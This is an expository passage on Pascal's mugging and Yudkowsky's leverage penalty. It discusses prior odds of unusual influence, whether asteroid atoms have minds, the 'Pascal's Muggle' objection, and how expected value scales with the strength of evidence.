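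Even with the penalty, we can believe that we have unusual influence. Yudkowsky supposes that about 10¹¹ humans will decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The prior probability of being in such a position is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Our eyes send us about a megabit per second, so looking around a room should be enough to convince us that we live on Earth.

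When we apply the penalty to atoms, the result depends on what we count. Suppose the penalty concerns minds, and engineers are deciding what to do with an asteroid of 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If the atoms have minds, each engineer has extraordinary influence over other minds, so the engineers should lower their credence that the atoms have minds by a factor of about 10²⁶. Looking around the room doesn't reverse this, because the room would look the same if the atoms felt nothing. The penalty then works much like self-sampling and raises the same problem of whether atoms are the kind of thing an engineer could have been.

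Yudkowsky says we can also count points in a network of causes and effects instead of agents. An atom is part of that network whether or not it has a mind. The engineers already know that they can move asteroids, just as a child knows that she can kick a stone containing 10²⁵ atoms, so they have all the evidence of influence they need. They don't know whether the atoms have any welfare, but this version of the penalty has no bearing on that question. In the mugging, by contrast, the influence is in doubt.

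Somebody might claim to have found a way to change empty space permanently, with effects that might last for 10^(10^(10^56)) years. If claims of influence were penalised in proportion to that number, the credence left would be too small for any evidence to raise to a noticeable level, because Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by at most about 10^(10^26) to one. Someone who applied the penalty strictly would have to disbelieve the discovery even if the equations were simple and every experiment confirmed them. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, and gives the example of a physicist who rejects a perfect theory of dark energy because it would let our descendants create too many people.

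The penalty can still lead to sensible action. If experiments favour the discovery by a billion to one, they multiply its expected value by a billion, and the total depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the number of years. An expected-value maximiser would then fund more experiments when the evidence improved and ignore a claim that had no evidence. Yudkowsky has no better proposal, but he is uneasy about someone who pays the mugger after seeing the sky split open while claiming to be practically certain that the money will do no good.
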